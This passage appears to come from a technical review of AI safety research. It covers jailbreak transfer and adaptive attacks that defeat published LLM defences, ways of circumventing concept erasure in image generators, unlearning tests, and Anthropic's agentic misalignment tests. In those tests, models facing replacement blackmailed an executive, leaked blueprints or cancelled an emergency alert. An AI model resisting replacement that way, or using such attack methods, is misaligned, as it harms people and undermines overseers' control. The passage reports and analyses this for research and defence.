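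Together, the studies suggest that a jailbreak transfers when it is strong and when the models respond to text in similar ways. When models have the same safety training, differences in their training data matter less than one might expect. A developer can therefore learn something from attacks on other models, but Chang and colleagues note that a newly pretrained model may need its own safety testing even if its data and safety training have not changed.

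### When the defence changes the attacks

All of these transfer tests use prompts written for a different model. Adaptive attackers write prompts for the model they are attacking and change their methods when it blocks them. This makes them the closest match to Lucas's argument, where they correspond to the producers in the Phillips curve example.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give a mathematical treatment of models that change the data they later receive. If θ stands for the model, its inputs after release come from a distribution D(θ) that depends on θ. In the earlier notation, where L(f, Q) is the average loss of model f on prompts from Q, the quantity to minimise is

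PR(θ) = L(θ, D(θ)),

which they call the performative risk. D(θ) corresponds to Lucas's b(λ), the behaviour that depends on the government's rule. Their framework also covers strategic classification, in which people alter their own details to get a better decision from a classifier, such as a bank's loan model.

Suppose a developer has a record of 1,000 attacks, of which 990 are type A and 10 are type B. A narrow defence that refuses every type A attack and no type B attack scores 99% on this record. A broad defence that refuses 70% of each type scores 70%, so the developer chooses the narrow one. If 900 of the type A attackers then switch to type B, there are 90 type A attacks and 910 type B attacks, and the narrow defence stops only 9% of them. The broad defence would have stopped 70% whatever the mix of the two types. The narrow defence therefore has a performative risk of 0.91 and the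 broad one 0.30, even though the narrow one scored higher on the recorded attacks.

The obvious response is to retrain on the new attacks. Perdomo and colleagues describe retraining as choosing each new model θₜ₊₁ to minimise L(θ, D(θₜ)), the loss on the data that results from deploying the previous model. Suppose over-refusal limits the developer to one narrow defence at a time. Retraining then produces a model that refuses only type B, the attackers return to type A, and the cycle repeats. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the loss function is sufficiently well behaved and a small change in the model causes only a small change in the data. A large language model's loss doesn't meet the first condition, and the second may fail because attackers may all switch at once when a method stops working.

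A model is performatively stable if it is already the best response to the data it produces, so retraining leaves it unchanged. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a broad class of methods that continually update a model converge to stability. But a stable model may perform badly. If every attacker has settled on a method that the model cannot learn to refuse, all the attacks succeed and retraining changes nothing. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which retraining leads to the model with the highest performative risk of all those available.

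The framework also simplifies the attackers by assuming that releasing the same model twice would produce the same data both times. Attackers learn and share what they find, so a defence that stops most attacks this year may stop fewer next year even if nobody changes the model.

### Testing defences against attackers who know them

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences, choosing whichever method seemed most promising for each and adjusting it to that defence. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. The defences were meant to stop either jailbreaks or prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material that a model reads on a user's behalf.

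The three defences that trained a model on known attacks did especially badly. Adaptive attacks succeeded against them 96% to 100% of the time, even against one that had let through only 2% of a fixed set of attacks. Four separate filters did little better. Attacks succeeded 71% of the time against one and more than 90% of the time against the rest. People were more successful attackers than the automated methods. In a contest, more than 500 participants collectively succeeded in every scenario, while an automated search succeeded in 69% of a selected subset.

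One prompt-injection defence relied on a test that attackers were not supposed to know about. An automated search without that knowledge succeeded 76% of the time, and one with full knowledge of the design succeeded 95% of the time. Secrecy made some difference, but most of the attacks' success did not depend on knowing the design.

These figures describe what a determined attacker can do, not how often a defence fails in ordinary use. Nasr and colleagues deliberately used ample computing power, and in the tests of filters they let the attacking program see the filter's confidence score. They also used different tests for different defences, so the rates can't be used to rank the defences. They recommend keeping filters as one layer of protection because filters stop less skilled attackers. But their results leave little reason to trust a near-zero success rate on a fixed list of attacks.

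### What defenders can achieve, and at what cost

Adversarial training means training a model on attacks. Training on a fixed list tends to produce something like the narrow defence in the example. Nasr and colleagues point out that in image recognition, the version that brought real robustness searches for new attacks on the current model throughout training. It minimises the average of

max ℓ(θ, x′),

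where x′ ranges over altered versions of an input x. The model therefore learns from the attackers' response to it and not from a record of their response to something else. The robustness extends only to the kinds of alteration that the search covers. R2D2's training against suffixes, for instance, did not protect it from past-tense requests. The search is also expensive for language models. One standard method makes 256,000 queries to produce a single suffix, and adversarial training would have to run some version of it again and again.

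Activation consistency training avoids much of this cost. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, took about 100 pairs of prompts for each model, each pair consisting of a plain harmful request and a disguised version. They trained the model to minimise

Σ ‖h(disguised) − h₀(plain)‖²,

where h is the new model's activations, h₀ is the original model's, and the sum covers every layer at the last few tokens before the answer. A model that refuses the plain request should then refuse the disguised one too. The method needs no example answers, which saves a lot of computation with models that reason at length.

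With the defence, the success rate of fixed jailbreaks fell to 4% or less in four of five models. Shah and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker against each defended model. Attackers trained this way succeeded nearly 100% of the time against undefended models, but almost never against three of the defended ones. The defence lowered scores on a general knowledge test by a few percentage points. This result is much better than those in Nasr and colleagues' study, but it comes from one type of automated attacker and no human attackers.

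The method did less well against prompt injection, and it did not protect Google's small Gemma 4 model from adaptive attacks. Neither did the alternative that Shah and colleagues tested, which trains the model to reproduce its original answers instead of its activations. On OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, one fixed set of attacks succeeded 4.4% of the time against the alternative and 29.6% against activation training. Under adaptive attack the order reversed, to 57.4% for the alternative and 37.0% for activation training. As in the worked example, a developer who relied on the fixed test would have picked the defence that was weaker against adaptive attacks.

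Separate classifiers check a conversation from outside the model. Angell and colleagues favour them because an attacker who imitates a model can learn about its built-in refusals but not about an external check, and because developers can update a classifier without retraining the model. The best-known example is Anthropic's, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained classifiers for prompts and answers on synthetic examples that language models generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. In more than 3,000 hours of attempts on a prototype, no participant found a universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that gets detailed answers to most forbidden questions.

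The prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. A later version cut the success rate of a set of synthetic jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, while increasing refusals in ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and compute use by 23.7%. When Anthropic opened this version to public attack for a week, four participants passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic's successor system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), refuses only 0.05% of ordinary traffic. It first runs a check that takes little compute, then sends only suspicious exchanges to a more compute-intensive classifier. It held up well, though not perfectly, in 1,700 hours of further attacks.

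These results can be reconciled with the failures of other filters. Most of the filters that Nasr and colleagues defeated were small models built to detect planted instructions, which can resemble ordinary text. Anthropic's classifiers cover a narrow range of dangerous subjects and also check the answer, which must contain the dangerous information to help the attacker. The human participants also had no confidence score to guide them. The classifiers still need to match the model's ability to interpret text because, as Wei and colleagues warned, a filter will miss a harmful answer written in an encoding it cannot read.

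Developers can also accept that some attacks will succeed and try to block them quickly. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) used a language model to generate variations on newly observed jailbreaks, then trained a prompt classifier on them. With one example of each type of attack, this method reduced success rates by a factor of more than 240 on similar attacks and more than 15 on less similar ones. Retraining the model itself can cause more over-refusal, as the experiment with past-tense refusals showed.

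The value of a quick response depends on how long attackers need to find something new. If they need 40 hours to find each jailbreak and the developer blocks it 10 hours later, they have a working jailbreak 20% of the time. This rises to 80% if blocking it takes 160 hours. The developer must also notice the attack, which is most likely when many people use it. Someone who finds a jailbreak, tells nobody and uses it once may get the answer before the developer has anything to retrain on.

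## Concept erasure in image generators and language models

Refusal training usually leaves a model's knowledge in place and is meant to control when the model uses it. Concept erasure is meant to remove the concept itself. It changes a trained image generator so that it no longer produces a chosen object, artistic style or subject, such as a living painter's style or nudity. If the concept were really gone, rewording the request would not bring it back. The first version of Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model that anyone can download, came with a filter for explicit images, but users could simply switch it off. One practical reason developers want erasure is that users could not disable it this way.

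Most erasure methods work well when the prompt names the erased concept, but much less well when the prompt describes it in other words. Many models can still draw the concept after erasure if someone finds the right input.

### How a prompt becomes an image

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which means that it generates images by removing noise. In training, a program adds random noise to a captioned image, and the model has to predict that noise from the noisy image and the caption. Training minimises

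‖ε − ε(xₜ, c, t)‖²,

where the first ε is the noise that the program added, xₜ is the image at noise level t, c is the caption, and ε(xₜ, c, t) is the model's prediction. To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise, subtracts part of the noise that the model predicts, and repeats this about 50 times. (Stable Diffusion does all this on a compressed version of the image, which saves computation.)

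The prompt enters through a text encoder, which turns words into lists of numbers called embeddings. Cross-attention layers then let each part of the image draw on those embeddings. To strengthen the prompt's effect, the program runs the model twice at every step, once with the prompt and once without, and uses

ε(xₜ, t) + α[ε(xₜ, c, t) − ε(xₜ, t)].

The term in brackets is what the prompt adds to the prediction, and α is often 7.5. Suppose the model predicts 2.0 for one number in the image without a prompt and 2.4 with the prompt "cat". The program then uses 2.0 + 7.5 × 0.4 = 5.0.

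### Training the model away from a word

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, introduced a method called Erased Stable Diffusion, or ESD. It needs the name of the concept but no images. A frozen copy of the original model acts as a teacher, and the edited copy learns to predict, when the prompt is c,

ε\*(xₜ, t) − η[ε\*(xₜ, c, t) − ε\*(xₜ, t)],

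where the star marks the frozen copy and η sets the strength of the erasure. This is the guidance formula with its sign reversed. In the cat example, with η = 1, the target is 2.0 − 0.4 = 1.6. If the prediction without a prompt stays at 2.0, the program now uses 2.0 + 7.5 × (−0.4) = −1.0 for "cat", so asking for a cat pushes the image away from cats.

The formula comes from a broader aim, which is to make an image x less probable the more strongly the original model associates it with the concept:

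P_new(x) ∝ P(x) / P(c | x)^η.

Taking logarithms, applying Bayes' rule to P(c | x) and differentiating gives the target, because the noise predictions are proportional to gradients of log probabilities. This aim covers every image, whatever the prompt, but the training loss is only the squared difference between the edited model's prediction for the prompt c and the target. A model that avoids cats for the prompt "cat" but still draws them for "kitten" could therefore have zero loss. As with refusal training on direct requests alone, the model can satisfy the objective by learning a rule about either the concept or the word. *CRCE* (2025) likewise criticises ESD for targeting one concept without considering related concepts.

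The effect on other words depends partly on which weights the training changes. One version, ESD-x, changes only the cross-attention layers, where the prompt enters. It removed Van Gogh's style when the prompt named him and left other painters' styles mostly unchanged. ESD-u changes the other layers, and it also removed traces of his style from other painters' work. Gandikota and colleagues used ESD-u to erase nudity because many prompts that lead to nude images never mention it. They trained on the single word "nudity" and tested on 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images. The number of images with exposed body parts fell from 796 to 134.

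Training on one word carried over to many prompts that did not contain it. According to the paper, users cannot circumvent the erasure even with access to the weights, but its main experiments did not use prompts designed to do so. The approach has since spread to newer image generators, and *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) adapts it to the Flux models.

### Finding another way to ask

In *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023) attacked seven erasure methods, including ESD, without changing any model's weights. They used a technique designed for adding a personal subject, such as the user's own dog, to an image generator. Given a few example images, a program searches for a new embedding, in effect a made-up word, that leads the model to reproduce them.

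When the prompt named an erased object, a classifier recognised it in 9.89% of images on average. With the learned embedding, the rate was 57.94%, compared with 77.9% for the original model. For the faces of two film stars, recognition rose from 8.15% to 67.13%. These averages include two methods that leave the weights unchanged and steer each image during generation, so the concept remained in those models. Among the five methods that change the weights, recognition of objects still rose from 3.5% to 50.0%.

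Pham and colleagues concluded that the methods were probably filtering inputs, so that the edited model responds differently to certain text but can still draw what the text used to mean. They also found that an embedding learned on an erased model produced the same concept in the original model, as expected if the edit had left most of the model intact.

The search uses example images, so it may teach the model the concept instead of finding it there. To check this, the researchers trained two small models on handwritten digits and left one digit out of the second model's data. The search worked much worse for the missing digit. It also worked worse in Stable Diffusion for concepts that were probably absent from its training data. These results make it less plausible that the search teaches the concept, but they don't show how much of the 50% came from the examples. The results also varied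 by object. Against an erasure method called Forget-Me-Not, the search recovered parachutes in 93.4% of images but no churches or English springer spaniels, so the claim that all seven methods can be fully circumvented is too strong.

### Ordinary paraphrases

Users can't type a learned embedding into a prompt box, because it is an arbitrary list of numbers. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *Receler*, tested what happens when users reword their prompts. They erased ten common objects, one per model, and had ChatGPT write 50 paraphrased prompts for each object. Many of these prompts place the object in a scene without naming it. One for "airplane" describes a stealth bomber over a desert.

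In *Semantic Surgery*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on more methods. The first two columns of figures show the percentage of images in which a detector still found the erased object. The last column shows how often it found the other nine objects when the prompt asked for them.

| Method | Erased object, simple prompt | Erased object, paraphrase | Other objects |
|---|---|---|---|
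| No erasure | 99.10% | 87.20% | 87.33% |
| ESD-x | 22.20% | 63.20% | 85.49% |
| ESD-u | 12.50% | 39.40% | 81.87% |
| Ablating Concepts | 3.30% | 47.60% | 85.53% |
| Unified Concept Editing (UCE) | 2.30% | 28.20% | 85.50% |
| Receler | 2.50% | 10.00% | 81.58% |
| MACE | 0.40% | 13.80% | 79.09% |
| Semantic Surgery | 1.50% | 2.00% | 85.56% |

The figures for simple prompts must be percentages of failed erasures, because the unedited model scores 99.10% and the paper treats lower figures as better. The paper describes them as percentages of successful erasures, which would make MACE the worst method.

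MACE did best on simple prompts, leaving the object in only 0.40% of images, but paraphrases raised this to 13.80%. Semantic Surgery, which the paper proposes, had the lowest rate on paraphrases, at 2.00%. The gap could be much larger for a single object. After Ablating Concepts erased birds, the detector found them in no images from simple prompts but in 82% of images from paraphrases. The unedited model drew the object less often from paraphrases than from simple prompts, so the gap isn't just due to paraphrases being better prompts.

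Huang and colleagues found the same pattern. Paraphrasing raised the share of images that still contained the object from 17.1% to 39.9% for ESD and from 17.1% to 42.4% for UCE, but only from 14.9% to 17.6% for their own method, Receler. The two studies used different detectors and their absolute rates can differ widely, so only comparisons within each study mean much. For example, Ablating Concepts left the object in 88.5% of images for simple prompts in the earlier study and 3.3% in the later one.

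UCE edits only the layers that process the prompt. Huang and colleagues suggest that a model edited this way can stop drawing cars when the prompt contains the word "car" but still draw jeeps, because it did not learn from the edit that a jeep is a kind of car.

Receler is more robust because it trains against attacks. The training alternates between searching for an embedding that brings the concept back and teaching a small added component to block it. This reduced the rate on paraphrases, which were not used in training, from 34.9% to 20.9%. Adding a term that confines the edit to the parts of the image that show the concept reduced it further to 17.6%. Training against one kind of attack therefore generalized to a different kind of prompt, but it generalized unevenly. Another attack recovered nudity from Receler models in 1.1% of images but violence in 59.2%.

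Semantic Surgery does not try to remove anything from the model. Before generation starts, it estimates how strongly the prompt's embedding e expresses the concept and subtracts that part:

e′ = e − ρ(e_concept − e_empty),

where ρ is the estimate, from 0 to 1, and e_empty is the embedding of an empty prompt. In the object test, the method also checked the finished image with a detector and tried again if the object had appeared. The best result on paraphrases therefore came from a better input filter with a check on the output. That may be all a company needs if it runs the model on its own servers. Someone who has downloaded the model can skip both steps.

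### Avoiding a concept and losing the ability to draw it

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways erasure can work. In guidance-based avoidance, the model steers away from the concept when prompted for it but could still generate it. In destruction-based removal, images of the concept become unlikely however the model is guided.

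To find out which was happening, they tried different ways of helping edited models produce the erased concept. They searched for a new embedding, as Pham and colleagues had done. They had the original model carry out the first 10 of 50 generation steps and the edited model finish the image. They also added extra noise at every step, so that generation could deviate further from its usual path, and kept the best of several attempts. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the erased concept, averaged over ten objects and three artistic styles, and how often it recognised unrelated concepts that the model should still be able to draw.

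| Method | Named in prompt | Learned embedding | Original model starts image | Extra noise | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 62.1% | 21.9% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 54.8% | 30.7% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 45.4% | 13.0% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 36.9% | 27.7% | 70.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 21.2% | 1.1% | 52.8% |
| Task Vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 6.1% | 11.0% | 60.4% |
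| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 3.2% | 2.7% | 52.2% |

When the prompt names the concept, all seven methods have low rates, between 0% and 4.4%. With a learned embedding, the rates range from 0.6% to 71.2%. UCE and both versions of ESD seem mostly to make the model avoid the concept rather than remove it. Gradient ascent, which directly trains the model to make images of the concept less probable, comes closest to removing it.

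No single test is enough to classify a method. RECE resisted a search for adversarial prompts, which succeeded only 7.2% of the time, but it did not resist a learned embedding. STEREO, which trains against adversarial prompts, resisted both kinds of search, yet it completed the erased concept in 21.2% of the images that the original model had started. It was most robust to the kind of input used in its training. A partial image contains some information about the concept, but evidently not enough to make every model complete it, since the model trained with gradient ascent did so only 3.2% of the time.

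Lu and colleagues also masked part of a picture and had the models fill it in. This test is less informative, because the classifier saw the whole picture, including parts the model had not filled in, and rates for all the edited models were between 61.7% and 69.1%.

The models also differed in what they drew in place of the erased concept. As the erasure grew stronger, gradient ascent and Task Vector tended to settle on one nearby alternative, while ESD gave a variety of images resembling those the model makes without a prompt. This fits ESD's target, which starts from the prediction without a prompt. None of these tests can prove that a concept is gone. In one case, adding extra noise made the model draw a church again after both kinds of search had failed.

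### Relearning as a test of removal

Another test is to fine-tune the model after erasure and see how quickly the concept returns. This could reveal an ability that prompts fail to elicit.

Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, tested whether brief retraining could restore ten erased objects. ESD had reduced recognition of the objects from 74.88% to 0.48%, and about 200 steps of training with a reversed version of ESD's formula raised it to 76.68%. The same training raised recognition from 11.24% to 48.80% in models edited with UCE. (The paper's text gives 59.03%, but the results for the ten objects average 48.80%.) Restoring one object took about six minutes on a single graphics card. Liu and Zhang concluded that both methods suppress concepts without removing them.

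The experiment supports that conclusion less well than it seems to. The reversed formula trains the model towards

ε(xₜ, c′, t) + γ[ε(xₜ, c, t) − ε(xₜ, t)],

where c′ is a broader concept, such as "building" when c is "church", and γ is positive. ESD has already trained the edited model to reverse the direction of the bracket. If the edited model supplied these predictions, the formula would push it even further from churches, so they probably came from the original model. In that case the training copied the concept from a model that still had it.

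Liu and Zhang also used example photographs with DreamBooth, a method for teaching image generators new subjects. Recognition reached 46.98% after ESD and 58.25% after UCE. Since DreamBooth can teach a model subjects it has never seen, some recovery would be likely even after complete removal. Liu and Zhang did not compare these results with those of a model that had never learned the object and was given the same training.

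### Restoring the missing signal

Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, intervened on the model's activations while it generated an image, leaving the weights and prompts unchanged. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to represent activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary.

They ran the original and erased models on pairs of prompts that differed only in the target, for example a cat and a dog in the same scene. This identified features that responded to the cat in the original model but responded less after erasure. They took the original model's values for 30 of these features and added them to the erased model's activations as it drew new scenes. As a control, they assigned the same values to randomly chosen features.

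Six erasure methods and 13 concepts gave 78 combinations, of which 67 were suitable for the test. The researchers counted a concept as recovered if the detector's success rate was at least 20 percentage points above the control and a statistical test also favoured the intervention. This happened in 40 of the 67 combinations. Recovery occurred in 26 of the 28 combinations for objects and nudity, and in 14 of the 39 for artistic styles and copyrighted characters and logos.

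The total of 40 is generous because it takes the better of two rules for choosing where to intervene, which separately gave 22 and 37 recoveries, and because the researchers had already seen some test results when they made design choices. For cats that UCE had erased, the success rate measured by the detector was 76% in the main experiment. In a fresh test with the procedure fixed beforehand, it was 15% (7 out of 48), compared with none out of 48 for the control. The difference is real but falls short of the researchers' own threshold. Human judges were more favourable, finding a recognisable cat in the requested scene in 10 of 20 images sampled from the same combination, compared with 1 of 20 for the control. In a small test on a Flux model, the intervention did little better than the control, succeeding 11 times out of 48 against 8.

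This experiment shares a weakness with the relearning tests, because the added values came from the original model. Shi and colleagues found that the same values could produce the concept even when the prompt did not mention it, and they leave open how much the erased models had retained. The results do suggest that much of what a model uses to draw a cat still works once something replaces the signal from the word "cat". This is unsurprising, since five of the six methods edit only the layers where the prompt enters. The sixth, ESD-u, allowed recovery for 5 of 13 concepts, compared with 35 of 54 combinations of method and concept for the other five. In Lu and colleagues' tests, a learned embedding and a started image also recovered concepts less often from ESD-u than from UCE, ESD-x and RECE, which edit only those layers, but extra noise showed no such pattern.

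### Why thorough erasure damages related concepts

In Lu and colleagues' results, the three methods that best resisted a learned embedding were also the three worst at drawing unrelated concepts. Gandikota and colleagues saw a similar trade-off when they varied the strength η of one method, ESD-u. Raising η from 1 to 10 increased the share of nudity removed from 83% to 92%, but it also increased the drop in a classifier's accuracy at recognising ordinary objects from 7% to 34%.

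A simplified cross-attention layer shows where the conflict comes from. The layer multiplies a word's embedding p by a matrix of weights W. Suppose a developer wants the output for the erased word to change by v. The smallest change to W that achieves this also changes the output for any other embedding q of the same length by

v × cos(p, q),

where cos(p, q) is the similarity of the two embeddings. A paraphrase with a similarity of 0.8 gets 80% of the change, which is what the developer wants. But a related concept that the model ought to keep also gets 80% of the change if its similarity is 0.8. The edit alone cannot tell the two apart. Developers can list concepts to protect, and then they have the original problem again, because the protection need not extend to concepts missing from the list. Real models have many layers, and later ones may separate what this one confuses, so the conflict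 is less rigid in practice.

Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues (2026), in *Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure*, used celebrities to study concept erasure. After erasing Barack Obama, for example, a model should still be able to draw Will Smith. They found that existing methods can preserve images in general fairly well, but they call preserving such closely related concepts an unsolved problem.

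Chatthee and colleagues' method moves the erased concept away from its old representation but requires it to keep a set share of its similarity to a general concept, such as "person". In their example, "nurse" starts with a similarity of 0.9 to "professional" and "street performer" with 0.4. If each must keep 80%, the minimum is 0.72 for the nurse and 0.32 for the street performer. A single fixed minimum would be too lenient for the nurse or too strict for the street performer. They report that the method balances erasure and preservation better than earlier methods for celebrities, artistic styles, and branded characters and products. They tested preservation on celebrities and styles that were not used in training, so the improvement is not limited to concepts that the training explicitly protected.

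Better methods can sometimes improve both robustness to paraphrases and the drawing of other objects, as Receler did compared with MACE in Xiong and colleagues' test. But part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as the concept. Lu and colleagues ask whether erasing Van Gogh should also affect Edvard Munch. When Gandikota and colleagues erased churches, the model left out the crosses but still drew the buildings, and a classifier recognised 54.2% of them as churches. Developers have to decide what the concept includes before they can test whether the erasure went too far or not far enough. Over-refusal poses the same problem for refusal training.

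### Unlearning in language models

Researchers who try to remove knowledge from language models call the process unlearning. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give it a strict definition. Take the fact that the World Health Organization began in 1948, and imagine that it had begun in 1949 instead. Unlearning has removed the fact only if the final weights would have been the same in both cases, apart from random variation in training. In symbols,

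I(U(θ), Y) = 0,

where Y is the answer, θ is the original weights, U(θ) is the weights after unlearning, and I is the mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

Deeb and Roger designed a practical test of whether unlearning removes facts from a model or only hides them. They collected facts that give almost no help in guessing one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and applied unlearning to all of them. They then retrained the model on 628 of the facts and tested it on the remaining 157. If its accuracy on those 157 returns, the model must have kept them, because the retraining cannot have taught them. This avoids the main weakness of relearning tests that train a model on the same information it is supposed to have lost.

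Deeb and Roger tested three methods, mainly on Llama 3 8B. One trains the model to make the facts less probable, one disrupts its activations on the subject, and one trains it on wrong answers. For facts from pretraining, the retrained models reached at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model had after the same retraining. To check that retraining did not just improve the model's guesses, they also retrained a model on some invented birthdays it had never seen. It then answered at most 31.2% of four-option questions about the rest correctly, where guessing gives 25%. This control covers only invented facts, so for real ones the test still depends on how well the researchers avoided overlap between the facts used for retraining and those used for testing.

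When the researchers taught a model the invented birthdays by fine-tuning and then applied unlearning, two of the three methods had recovery rates below 35%, which is close to what guessing would give if the original model knew nearly all the answers. The same methods had failed on facts from pretraining. Studies that teach a model facts and then remove them may therefore make unlearning look more thorough than it would be for real hazardous knowledge.

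Whether a language model seems to have unlearned something can also depend on the format of the question. Deeb and Roger cite Lynch and colleagues, who recovered information from a model that had supposedly forgotten the Harry Potter books. Several methods worked, including simply changing the question format. Deeb and Roger's own experiments used plain text to make models unlearn facts and multiple-choice questions to test them, so that a method could not succeed by suppressing one format. The method that makes facts less probable worked best when the unlearning data and the test had the same format. As in the image experiments, a developer who tests with the training format will overestimate how much the model has forgotten.

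Passing this test would not prove that the facts were removed either, because if a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on some facts might not uncover the others. Deeb and Roger tried to build a hard case for the test by training a model to hide particular people's birthdays while still giving other people's. Retraining still raised the model's accuracy on the hidden birthdays from 35% to 83%.

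### Leaving the knowledge out of pretraining

Filtering a subject out of the pretraining data has been the most durable way to keep a model from knowing it so far. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted relearning for far longer than the unlearned models that Che and colleagues tested. A filtered model has no suppressed ability that a new wording could bring out, so its ignorance should not depend on the prompt.

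Filtering works only as well as the filter, though, and Pham and colleagues note that standard filters leave many offensive images in the data. Stability AI tried to remove explicit images from the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0. Gandikota and colleagues found that the model still produced 417 images with exposed body parts, compared with 796 from version 1.4 on the same prompts. In Xiong and colleagues' comparison, the filtered version 2.1 reduced the number of exposed body parts from 751 to 515, while ESD-u, an edit that takes little compute, reduced it to 55. The comparison doesn't show which approach would last longer under attack, and a stricter filter might have done better.

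Developers must also choose what to filter before they train the model. Gandikota and colleagues report that training Stable Diffusion 2.0 took 150,000 GPU-hours, whereas ESD needs 1,000 small training steps, so filtering is a poor way to fix a problem discovered after release. Filtering also raises the same question about related concepts, since many texts have both harmful and harmless uses. A model that never learned a subject can still use the missing material if a user pastes it into the prompt.

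## Anthropic's blackmail tests and training on prompts that resemble them

Pretraining gives a model expectations about how characters behave, including AI characters in fiction. Anthropic now thinks these expectations largely explain why its Claude 4 models, which normally refused harmful requests in chat, would blackmail an executive in a simulated company. When its researchers trained a model on scenarios that resembled the tests, misbehaviour in the tests nearly stopped, but misbehaviour in other situations did not fall with it.

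### The 2025 tests

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) describes tests of 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers. Each model played Alex, an AI agent that handled a fictional company's email and could send messages without anyone's approval. In the main scenario, Alex's instructions gave it the goal of serving American interests. Alex learned from the emails that an executive named Kyle was about to replace it with a system that had a different goal, and that Kyle was having an affair.

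Nobody told the models to blackmail Kyle, but the researchers had repeatedly revised the scenario to make two Claude models misbehave more, and they had removed the alternatives. For example, employees had already failed to change Kyle's mind, and nobody could reach the chief executive in time.

In a second scenario, a rival company that shared the model's goal asked it for confidential defence blueprints. In a third, which Anthropic calls extremely contrived, Kyle was trapped in a server room and would die if the model cancelled the emergency alert. The table gives the rates for eight of the models, from 100 runs each.

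| Model | Blackmail, replacement with a different goal | Blackmail, replacement with the same goal | Espionage, no replacement | Cancelling the alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 100% | 90% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% | 54% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% | 37% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% | 25% | 17% | 22% |
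| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% | 6% | – |

The last column omits models that cancelled the alert more than 1% of the time even when they had no conflict with Kyle, because they may have misunderstood the scenario.

When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals, no model blackmailed anyone, and only one leaked documents, in one of 100 runs. The results depended heavily on the details of the scenario. GPT-4.1's blackmail rate fell from 80% to about 0% when its replacement shared its goal, and Claude Opus 4's espionage rate ranged from 2% to 84% depending on which of eight goals it had. Even with an explicit instruction not to use personal affairs as leverage, Opus 4's blackmail rate was 37%, down from 96%.

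The tests show that a model's refusals in chat are a poor guide to what it will do in an agentic setting, but these rates are not estimates of how often agents misbehave in ordinary use. Anthropic knew of no real case when it published the tests. It also notes that the emails put the affair and the shutdown side by side, which may have led models to treat the affair as something they were supposed to use.

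### Why Claude 4 blackmailed

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic conclude in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) that a gap in safety training was largely responsible for the behaviour of the Claude 4 models. The vast majority of that training was chat in which the model used no tools, so it may have taught the model little about how to act as an agent. If so, the model would treat the test as the start of a dramatic story and act as its pretraining suggested an AI in such a story would. The researchers also considered whether Anthropic's training in good behaviour had accidentally rewarded such actions, and whether the tendency had carried over from training meant to improve the models' capabilities.

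Part of their evidence comes from changing the AI's name. In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much less often when the AI was named Claude than when it had a random name, although the rate was still quite high. The name doesn't affect whether sabotage is wrong, so some of the model's good behaviour depended on a superficial cue. The result also counts against the first explanation. If training had rewarded the Claude character for such actions, using its name should have made them more likely. The 2025 tests used the name Alex, which may have raised the Claude models' rates of misbehaviour.

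Kutasov and colleagues also changed the model's expectations directly. They trained a pretrained model on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs, none written specifically about blackmail, and then gave it the same chat training as a comparison model. The model trained on the stories misbehaved significantly less in the tests.

Their remaining evidence is that a small model's behaviour kept improving during reinforcement learning. If the rewards had encouraged blackmail, more of this training should have made the behaviour worse. But the run used only tasks meant to teach harmlessness, so it is good evidence against the first explanation and little evidence against the second, which concerns training for other abilities. Fixing the behaviour also doesn't prove what caused it. The gap in coverage is the best supported of the three explanations, but the case against the second is weaker than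 Kutasov and colleagues suggest.

Another experiment tests the coverage explanation more directly. The researchers took chat tasks in which a user makes a harmful request or attempts a jailbreak. They kept the user's message unchanged but added definitions of tools the model could call and longer, more varied system prompts, which are the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. The tasks still had little in common with the blackmail test, because the tools were never useful and a human user was always present. Yet the model improved faster on the tests when its training included these versions.

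Kutasov and colleagues call the reduction in misbehaviour substantial in their introduction and the gain "small but significant" in their results. They changed the system prompts as well as the tools, so the tools may not account for the whole effect. Still, the direction of the effect is what one would expect. As with Rules A and B, chat training alone cannot favour a model that refuses all harmful requests over one that refuses them only when it has no tools. Training with tools available can, even if the model never uses them.

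### Training on near-copies of the test

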